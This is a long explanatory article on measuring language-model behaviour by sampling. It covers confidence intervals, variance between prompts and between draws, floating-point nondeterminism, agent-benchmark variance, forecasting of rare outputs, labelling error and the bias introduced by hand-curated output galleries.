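Developers often want uniform answers. A chatbot should give the same boiling point for water each time it is asked, and one that refuses to help build a weapon should refuse every time. Wu and colleagues worried about lost variety but found clear benefits in programming. On 100 easy competition problems, solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were correct more than twice as often as the average human solution, ran faster and used less memory.

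On this view, the term "mode collapse" is misleading because the model has learned which answers are best, and samples at temperature 1 correctly show that it nearly always gives them. Even the Great Lakes result might not be a sign of collapse, since Lake Michigan is the only one of the five entirely within the United States. A researcher who raised the temperature to get more varied answers would be measuring mistakes that the model doesn't normally make.

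The argument works well where some answers are better than others, but it can't explain all of the narrowing. When Wu and colleagues compared only correct programs, the models' solutions still used a narrower range of methods than people's did. Uniform praise misrepresents books that readers disagreed about, and rolls of a fair die shouldn't favour the highest number. In these cases, the prompt or the human record supports more variety than the model produced.

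Researchers can measure this uniformity the same way whether it is good or bad. If a model praises a book in 98 of 100 draws at temperature 1, praise is its typical response to that prompt. Deciding whether the praise is accurate or a fault requires evidence from outside the draws, such as reviews from real readers.

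## Deciding how many outputs to draw and what to count

A model that praised a book in 98 of 100 draws could have an underlying rate from about 93% to 99%, because another hundred draws could give a slightly different count. That uncertainty depends on the number of draws and the number of prompts they came from. Mistakes in deciding which replies count as praise add uncertainty that more draws don't remove.

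### Turning a behaviour into a yes-or-no question

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a behaviour as a rule $B$ that gives each output a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't. Each prompt $x$ then has its own probability of producing the behaviour,

$$p(x) = \Pr[B(o) = 1]$$

where $o$ is one draw for that prompt. The rate for a set of prompts is the average of $p(x)$ over the set.

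Most of the work in counting goes into writing the rule for what counts. If the rule is "Does the model flatter the user?", two readers could disagree about a reply that calls a question great and then answers it coldly. "Does the first sentence praise the user or the user's work?" is much easier to apply, but it misses any flattery later in the reply, so the result should be called a rate of opening praise.

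The rule has to cover empty replies, refusals and replies that hit the length limit, so that none of them drop out of the count.

Researchers should also fix the rule before anyone reads the draws it will apply to. Someone who reads fifty replies will nearly always notice some odd habit in six of them. To find out how common the habit is, they need to write it down and count it in fresh draws.

### How far a count can be from the rate

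Suppose 18 of 50 draws for one prompt show the behaviour, which is 36%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent draws, which measures how much the share would typically vary from one set of draws to another:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 6.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 49%. If the study were repeated 100 times, a sound method would produce intervals containing the true rate in about 95 of them.

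The simple formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval is a better default:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If 18 of 50 outputs show the behavior, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is 24% to 50%. That is narrow enough to reject a claim that the model nearly always does it, but too wide to tell a rate of 30% from one of 45%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many outputs.

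| Draws showing the behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 50 | 24% to 50% |
| 72 of 200 | 30% to 43% |
| 288 of 800 | 33% to 39% |

If none of 100 draws shows the behaviour, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never happens. It is better to calculate the chance of seeing nothing in 100 draws, which is $(1-r)^{100}$ for a true rate of $r$. This chance is 37% if the rate is 1%, and just under 5% if the rate is 3%. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, or about $3/n$ if the behaviour appears in none of $n$ draws. This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval for 100 draws is slightly higher, at 3.7%.

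### Variation between draws and variation between prompts

These intervals are valid for 50 draws from one prompt if the claim is only about that prompt. They are also valid for one draw from each of 50 randomly chosen prompts, and the claim can then cover all prompts of that kind. They are wrong for ten draws from each of five prompts.

If the five prompts produced the behaviour in 10, 6, 2, 0 and 0 of ten draws each, the total is again 18 of 50, but the result depends heavily on which five prompts the researcher picked. The standard error across the five prompts' rates is 19 percentage points instead of 6.8. A 95% interval that allows for having only five prompts runs from 0% to about 90%.

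Miller separates the two sources of variation. With $n$ prompts and $K$ draws for each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{overall mean}) = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the rates across prompts. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of a single draw around its prompt's rate $p$, which for a yes-or-no behaviour is the average of $p(1-p)$. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding draws per prompt shrinks only the second.

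In Miller's example, the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1/6. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are as follows.

| Draws per prompt | Total draws | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 |

With 100 prompts, going from 10 draws per prompt to 100 takes 9,000 more draws but lowers the standard error by less than a third of a point, because the standard error can't fall below 2.9 with that many prompts. A total of 1,000 draws gives a standard error of 1.6 if each draw uses a different prompt, but 9.2 if the draws are spread over only ten prompts. A researcher who pooled the draws from those ten prompts and applied the simple formula would wrongly report 1.6. Averaging the draws for each prompt first, then computing the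 standard error across those averages, avoids this mistake.

Ten rewordings of one request count more like one prompt than ten separate ones. Miller recalculated the uncertainty for three published tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage. Allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H.

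The between-prompt term disappears if the study is only about the prompts it tests. A company that wants to know how its chatbot answers the 20 questions on its help page isn't sampling from a larger set, so extra draws per prompt keep making its estimate more precise. Finding out which prompts trigger a behaviour also takes several draws per prompt, since one draw can't distinguish a prompt with a 50% rate from one with a 100% rate.

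Average accuracy can be steady while individual answers change a lot. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At temperature 1, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the ten repeats, but the model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just half of the questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did so on 94%.

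Two models are easier to compare if they get the same prompts, because a prompt that brings out a behaviour in one often does so in the other. Taking the difference on each prompt removes this shared variation. If the two models' rates vary equally across prompts and have a correlation of 0.5, and within-prompt variance is negligible, the variance of the difference falls by half. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

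### Miller's case against lowering the temperature

Within-prompt variance comes from random sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce it, unless the lower temperature is what the researcher wants to study (under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!").

His first example is a true-or-false test with one-token answers, in which the probability of a correct answer is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one draw per prompt, the total variance is 1/4 at temperature 1 as well, so greedy decoding doesn't reduce it. More draws per prompt at temperature 1 could remove up to two thirds of that variance, whereas after greedy decoding only more prompts can reduce it.

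In the second example, the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1 and average 67%. Greedy decoding rounds three quarters of them up to 1 and the rest down to 0, so the score becomes 75%. With one draw on each of 100 prompts, greedy decoding lowers the standard error only slightly, from 4.7 points to 4.3, but puts the estimate about 8 points above the model's true average.

If the answer is a single token and the software provides token probabilities, Miller recommends reading the probability directly. This removes the within-prompt variance without changing the model's behaviour. This method doesn't work when the model reasons before answering or when the behaviour can be worded in many ways. He then recommends drawing several outputs per prompt, until the within-prompt variance contributes little compared with the variation between prompts.

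### Why temperature 0 can still give different outputs

Although greedy decoding involves no random draw, the way computers add numbers often makes it produce different texts from the same prompt.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit format widely used to run language models, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. This is just over half that gap, so adding it to 1 gives 1.008 after rounding. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 also rounds down to 1.

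A model's logits come from very long sums. The order of addition depends on the type and number of graphics chips (GPUs) and on the batch, the requests that a chip processes together. Willison (2025) quotes a post by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who identify the batch as the main reason that online services give varying answers. Batch size changes with the load on the server, which customers can't control because it depends on what other customers are doing.

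Rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first. In one case Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead, and the rest of the output continued from that word.

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For two models that answered without long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy on the same problems was just under 2 points. Calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation.

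Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, measured how often hosted models gave exactly the same output at temperature 0 when asked for the same program. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated itself every time, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different programs in 50 runs. Different text didn't always mean different behaviour. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different programs in ten runs, and all six passed every test. Of Mistral Medium's 50 programs for that task, only 31 compiled and passed.

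Engineers can remove much of this variation, though the model then runs somewhat more slowly. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition in the calculations that make up most of a model's computation. The results then matched to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia chips.

They also found that some apparent randomness came from the date rather than arithmetic. Llama 3.2 software puts the current date into the model's instructions by default, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. This alone produced differences between chips on up to 38% of prompts. Saving the full text given to the model is an easy way to catch such problems.

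Greedy decoding would not measure how often a model gives an answer when sampled, even if it were perfectly repeatable, because it would produce the same answer a thousand times whether the model favored that answer slightly or overwhelmingly.

### Unstable probabilities at temperature 1

Rounding affects ordinary sampling too, because it changes the probabilities before the draw. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured those changes in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran exam questions through four open models in batches with other questions, repeated each test 50 times, and compared the probabilities at every position until the texts diverged.

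Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The noticeable changes were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Larger batches made these changes bigger, while the model, its size and the brand of chip made little difference.

The pattern follows from the softmax function. If rounding raises one token's logit by 0.1 in a choice between two tokens, a 50% probability for that token becomes 52.5%, but a 99% probability becomes only 99.1%.

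Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect on text sampled above temperature 0 is probably not negligible, though they measured probabilities, not the resulting texts. The effect is often harmless to an estimate of a rate. If a token's probability varies around 50% independently from one draw to the next, the token still appears in half of the draws on average, and the count is no more variable than before. The danger is a shift that all draws share, which could happen if a laboratory ran the whole study on one machine with a fixed batch size. More draws on that machine would not average out the shift.

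Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times above temperature 0 and reporting the mean with error bars, or using 32-bit precision for a single greedy run. Repeated sampling suits a study of typical behaviour much better.

### Sixty thousand agent runs

Small differences have more time to grow when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

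The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. An agent that solved 31% of the problems in one run and 33% in the next might not have improved.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both. Temperature 0 did delay the first difference between two runs, from the 5th token to the 56th in the median case.

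In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and ended with a faulty fix, while in the second it searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each agent, and a difference of 5 points takes two.

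Those numbers cover only variation between runs on the same 500 problems. The variance formula gives a rough estimate of the variation due to the choice of problems. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs implies a within-problem variance of about 0.05 per attempt, out of a total of 0.215. The remaining 0.165 comes from some problems being harder than others. Averaging ten runs therefore gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for the score on these 500 problems but about 1.8 points for the score on similar problems in general, and running the benchmark a hundred times wouldn't reduce the second figure.

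### Behaviours too rare to see

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 outputs will probably not show up in a test of 100 draws, but a popular chatbot would produce it many times a day.

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more draws than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within about plus or minus 50%, a researcher needs roughly 15 occurrences, or about 15,000 draws if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

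How the draws are spread across prompts matters even more here. In an earlier example, a model showed a behaviour in half of its draws on 1% of prompts and never on the others. One draw from each of a thousand random prompts would almost certainly reveal the behaviour, but a hundred draws from each of ten random prompts would miss it about nine times out of ten, because none of the ten would trigger it.

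Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a way to forecast behaviours too rare for a test to catch. They start from the observation that a prompt that has never produced the behaviour may still have a small, measurable probability of doing so. The method estimates that probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the riskiest ones:

1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use.
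2. Estimate each prompt's probability $p$ of producing the behaviour, either by sampling many times or by reading token probabilities.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log(1/n) = a\psi_n + b$, where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds.
5. Extend the line to a larger $n$ and convert the score back to a probability.

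On this line, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, or a probability of 0.6%. The riskiest in 100,000 would have about 2%.

The straight line relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape and that the test set is large enough to reach that tail. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope.

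Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

The average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

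Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half.

The method doesn't account for changes in the prompts. Attackers adapt their requests to what works, and new uses bring new kinds of prompts, so a forecast from last month's traffic may no longer apply. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend to millions or billions of prompts, but checking this would take far more draws than they could make.

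Low probabilities can also add up without any single dangerous prompt. The chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ draws, one from each prompt, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

### Mistakes in labelling

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct. If a person, program or model that labels outputs catches a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the measured rate is

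$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

where $r$ is the true rate. A labeller that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest turns a true rate of 36% into 34%, which hardly matters. The same labeller turns a true rate of 1% into 2.9%, and most of the flagged outputs are then mistakes. If the model never shows the behaviour, the labeller still reports 2%. Drawing more outputs only makes the wrong figure more precise.

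Finding zero cases is weaker evidence if the labeller misses some. If the labeller catches only half of the real cases, finding none in 100 draws is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%.

Labels produced by software can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Jacopin first scored one set of generated programs with a custom script, which reported 88%. The programming language's own test tool gave the correct figure, 100%. In their repeated-sampling test, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as useful to an attacker if it contained a certain keyword, a rule they describe as a proxy. This rule would count a refusal that mentions the keyword as a success and miss working instructions that avoid it.

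Checking a labeller means having people label a random sample of the same outputs without seeing its verdicts. With estimates of $s$ and $f$, a researcher can correct the rate by rearranging the formula:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{measured}} - f}{s - f}$$

For rare behaviours, a small error in the estimate of $f$ can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the measured rate is 2.9%, an $f$ of 2% gives a true rate of 1%, but an $f$ of 2.9% gives zero, and distinguishing the two takes thousands of hand-checked outputs. It usually takes less work to have people read every output the labeller flagged, plus a random sample of those it passed.

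Overall agreement is a poor test of a labeller when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of outputs show the behaviour, a program that always answers "no" agrees with a perfect reader on 99% of them. A comparison between two models requires checking the labeller separately on each model's outputs, because a labeller that mistakes one model's polite phrasing for flattery will create a difference even if both flatter equally often.

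## Selecting temperature-one outputs by hand

Most people form an impression of a language model from curated outputs, which are samples that someone chose to publish after reading several. Some of the best-known collections come from writers who sampled at or near temperature 1, which gave them plenty of variety, and then picked out the good texts by hand. Whether such a collection represents the model depends on how selective the writer was and on what readers take the examples to show.

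### What selection does to the probabilities

Suppose a curator reads draws one at a time and keeps each text $y$ with probability $s(y)$, which is high for texts the curator likes and low for the rest. The texts on show then follow the distribution

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)\,s(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,s(y')}$$

where $P$ is the model's own distribution. The sum underneath is the share of all draws that the curator keeps, which is the selection ratio. The formula has the same form as the target of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the curator's $s(y)$ in place of the exponential of the reward. Discarding texts therefore does to a gallery roughly what that training does to a model, except that the model stays as it was.

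If a behaviour has rate $r$ and the curator keeps draws that show it $k$ times as readily as other draws, its share of the gallery is

$$\frac{kr}{kr + 1 - r}$$

If a behaviour appears in 10% of draws, and the curator is eight times as likely to keep a draw that shows it as one that doesn't, the behaviour makes up 47% of the gallery. This can happen without the curator intending it. For example, someone who keeps 40% of the funny replies and 5% of the others has a $k$ of eight.

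| True rate | Kept twice as readily | Eight times | Fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 85% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

A reader who knew $k$ could divide the odds in the gallery by it to recover the odds among all the draws. But curators rarely know their own $k$, and the selection ratio alone gives only wide limits on the share of draws that were sad. Suppose a curator shows 1 in every 20 draws they read, and half of the texts shown are sad and half are cheerful. Each half is 2.5% of the draws, so between 2.5% and 97.5% of the draws were sad. If the curator had kept 1 in 3, the limits would be 17% and 83%.

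The formula also assumes that the curator judges each text on its own, but most people leave out repeats. When researchers asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes in 2023, more than 90% of the replies were the same 25 jokes. If a curator kept one copy of each, the gallery would look varied, and readers wouldn't see the repetition, which is the most typical thing about the model's jokes.

### Measuring selection in bits

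Choosing one text from $n$ adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is 2.3 bits for 1 in 5 and 6.6 bits for 1 in 100. It can add less. For example, someone who keeps every hundredth text without reading any adds no information.

The curator can choose a text for the gallery only if it appears among the draws they read. The chance that a particular text appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability, so choosing 1 in 100 can't make any text more than 100 times as likely. Changing the temperature has no such limit. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of heads to 69% on each toss, which makes a run of 100 heads about 1.6 million times as likely.

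Choosing one page from 100 adds at most about 6.6 bits of information, which is very little for a long text. If pages are typed at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space, the first character matches a given text once in 27 tries, and the first two both match once in 729. The best of 100 such pages would probably match the first character but not the second. So if a curator picks a coherent page from 100 language model samples, almost all of the coherence comes from the model.

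A claim about behaviour, however, may depend on very few bits, because it can be as simple as whether or not a chatbot threatened its user. If the chatbot does so in 1% of outputs, a curator who keeps 1 in 100 can publish only threats. The bit count limits how much of a text's content the curator can have supplied, but readers can still be badly wrong about how often the model behaves that way.

### Loom and repeated choices

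Selection becomes much stronger when the curator chooses partway through a text. Janus built a tool for this, called Loom, while working with GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The user enters a prompt and sets the number and length of continuations. The model might write five continuations of a few dozen words each, the user picks one, and the model writes five more from that point. The possible texts form a tree, and the finished work is one path through it.

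Choosing among five continuations ten times in a row adds up to 23 bits of selection. This is as strong as choosing one complete text from $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, although the user has read only 50 short passages. Reading 50 complete texts and keeping the best adds at most 5.6 bits. Even if the user truthfully reports keeping one passage in five, most readers would greatly underestimate the selection behind the whole text.

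Suppose half of all continuations make a story darker. Ten dark turns in a row would then occur in about 1 in 1,000 unselected stories. A Loom user who wants a dark story and generates five continuations at each step will find at least one dark continuation at 97% of steps, and can choose a dark turn all ten times in 73% of attempts. Someone who read the result might conclude that the model strongly favors dark stories.

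Each chosen passage also becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Janus used Loom to write fiction with base models, steering them towards dreamlike, incoherent stories and letting the incoherence build. Eventually the characters began to wonder whether an incoherent AI was simulating them. The model generated those lines, but Janus's earlier choices had made them much more likely than at the start.

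Loom can also help someone study a model if they look at every branch instead of choosing one. The five continuations at any point are then an ordinary sample of what the model does after that text.

### Published examples from GPT-2 to GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, its best-known example was a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said the story took ten tries, which is at most 3.3 bits of selection. It had also used top-k truncation, so the text didn't come from the model's unmodified distribution. Readers couldn't judge how much worse the other nine tries were.

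OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 printed four "uncurated" poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. The researchers chose a prompt after trying a few, then published the next four poems the model produced from it, without selecting among them. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p of 0.9 and cut each poem off where the model began a new title or started commenting in prose.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who published a large collection of GPT-3's poetry and fiction that year, compared models by how many samples a person has to read to find one worth showing.

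| Model | Poems read for each one worth showing | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | A few hundred | About 8 |
| Largest GPT-2 | 50 to 100 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| GPT-3 | 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.3 |

This is a sensible measure of progress, and it is easier to understand than a small improvement in a model's prediction score. However, the figures are one person's estimates, and a reader's idea of what is worth showing may well change as models improve. Gwern had also trained GPT-2 further on poetry, while for GPT-3 he relied on prompts that he refined until they worked. The ratio of 1 in 5 leaves out the outputs he read while refining those prompts.

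Software may have done some of the selecting too. OpenAI's interface had a "best of" setting, which generated several outputs and returned only the one with the highest total probability. With the setting at 20, a writer who published the first text shown would be publishing one selected from 20. Gwern tried the setting extensively and found it seemed to help with questions that have one right answer. For poetry, it made GPT-3 more likely to repeat itself or to reproduce poems from its training data. This fits the earlier point that a model's most probable texts are often unlike its ordinary ones.

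### What a chosen text can show

One argument for curation is that every text shown is an unaltered draw from the model. Unlike a lower temperature or a truncation rule, selection at temperature 1 changes only which texts the reader sees. Picking one text from $n$ draws also makes any given text at most $n$ times as likely to appear as it was originally, so a small amount of selection can't make a very rare output common.

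A hand-picked collection can misrepresent a model even when every text in it is a genuine output. If a chatbot insults its users in 2% of draws, a page of 20 insults makes them look more common than they are. Published texts may also differ from what the model wrote, since people trim endings and remove stray lines, as OpenAI did with the Wallace Stevens poems.

Curation also lets a person judge the whole text, while temperature acts on one token at a time. An unlikely word in the first paragraph of a story may set up a good joke in the last. A low temperature makes that word rarer regardless of what follows, but a person can read the whole story before deciding whether to keep it. In the earlier example with openings A and B, a lower temperature made the most probable text rarer, but a person who wanted that text could keep it when it appeared.

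The drawback of selecting outputs by hand is that nobody else can repeat the selection exactly. Anyone with access to the model can sample at a temperature of 0.7 again, but they can't reproduce a curator's taste, and even the curator may choose differently a week later.

Selection also requires varied outputs. Post-training can reduce that variety, which makes it harder to find a good answer among many draws. The essay *Mode collapse* goes further and argues that post-training makes temperature useless, but one post-trained version of OLMo did write more varied stories at higher temperatures. If 98 of 100 draws are nearly the same, a curator has only two alternatives to choose from, and showing just those two will make the model look far more inventive than it is.

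### Proving that a model can do something

A single output can refute the claim that a model cannot do something. Gwern's rule is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a failure may come from a bad prompt or unsuitable settings. He argued that critics should ask whether any prompt works, and noted that GPT-3's score on one vocabulary test rose from below chance to more than 70% once people found better prompts.

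*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a case of this kind. Riley Goodside, known for his prompt experiments, had posted GPT-3's attempts to describe the shapes of letters. They were so bad that the model seemed to lack any knowledge of what letters look like. Janus noticed that the descriptions kept reusing the same few shapes and guessed that they came from text-davinci-002. When Janus wrote a prompt with examples that described each letter differently, the model's descriptions became fairly accurate. The examples may have taught the model something, but Goodside's outputs alone couldn't show that it lacked the knowledge.

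People can select failures as easily as successes. According to Gwern, the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong by trying many of them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the questions that the game had got wrong to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly.

The positive half of Gwern's rule also needs care, because a correct answer may be luck. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in ten draws. If each guess has a chance $g$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct guess in $n$ draws is at most $ng$. A correct six-digit number found in 100 draws is therefore strong evidence of ability, since random guessing would produce one at most once in 10,000 such searches.

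A selected output may also be copied. Gwern tried to get new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" from GPT-3, but even after he edited in fresh lines, the model went back to reproducing parts of the original. A poem that readers admire might be in the training data, so its quality doesn't prove that the model can write one as good.

An output can also show a narrower ability than it seems to. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its long, neatly rhymed poems convinced many people, including Gwern, that it had learned how words sound. He changed his mind after reading more of them. Nearly all had the same four-line stanzas, and the model failed when he asked it about unfamiliar rhymes or puns. He concluded that it had memorised many rhyming pairs and kept to a kind of verse that required only those. Another commenter tried some unusual words and found that ChatGPT rhymed many of them correctly,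 so the extent of its ability remained in dispute. A collection of its best poems could not have settled the matter, because a model could have written them whether it had learned how words sound or had only memorised rhyming pairs.

### The best of several attempts and the average attempt

Programmers have a standard measure of success for cases where someone keeps the best of several attempts. Called pass@k, it is the probability that at least one of $k$ draws works. If each draw succeeds independently with probability $p$,

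$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Average success | At least one of 10 works | At least one of 100 works | All 10 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Practically never |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Practically never |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 35% |

A curated gallery resembles pass@k, with a person's judgement in place of the automatic tests. If one in ten of a model's poems is good, a person who reads enough of them will almost always find one to publish, even though a single request will usually produce a poem that isn't good.

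To estimate pass@k, researchers generate more draws than they need and work out how often a random group of $k$ would include a success. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the usual formula for $n$ draws on one problem, of which $c$ succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ draws that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 20 draws, the success rate is 15%, while the estimated pass@5 is 60%.

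Two models with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass@k. Suppose one model solves each problem in half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Repeated attempts help only on problems the model sometimes solves, and only if somebody can recognise a correct solution.

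Jiang and colleagues object to using such figures for coding agents, because an engineer typically runs an agent once and needs that run to work. They also describe software that misuses the formula by counting the tests on a single program as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, even though the only attempt failed. Their objection is logically sound, but most of their evidence comes from simulated agents. They propose replacing the measure with "reliability@k", which applies the same formula to separate runs, so for any $k$ above 1 it still counts one success among several failures as a pass. The average success rate is the right figure for someone who will run the agent once.

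### What readers notice in whole texts

Reading full outputs is a good way to notice a behaviour before counting it. Janus asked text-davinci-002 for short comic stories in the style of the message board 4chan. The narrator was a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired through Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed it was sentient. In sample after sample, the lawyer gave up and left just as the story was getting started. When Janus restarted the model from a slightly later point, the stories ended in much the same way.

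No existing test would have measured how often a fictional lawyer walks out, and an average score for quality or safety would have hidden the pattern. The pattern mattered to Janus because such stories were probably very unlike anything in the model's post-training, which made it harder to explain the repetition as a stock answer learned there.

A later reviewer of *Mysteries of mode collapse* defended this kind of work on similar grounds. The reviewer had seen little published research that examined models' open-ended behaviour using questions suggested by the outputs instead of chosen in advance. The reviewer argued that language models behave in so many ways that reading a lot of output without a fixed question helps researchers decide what to study next.

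The objection is that a pattern found this way may be a coincidence until somebody counts it in fresh draws.

Janus had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and its successors, and had seen the dull and failed outputs along with the striking ones. Such experience gives the curator of a gallery a rough sense of how common each kind of output is, which readers can't get from the chosen examples alone.

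### How often did the model dodge the question about bugs?

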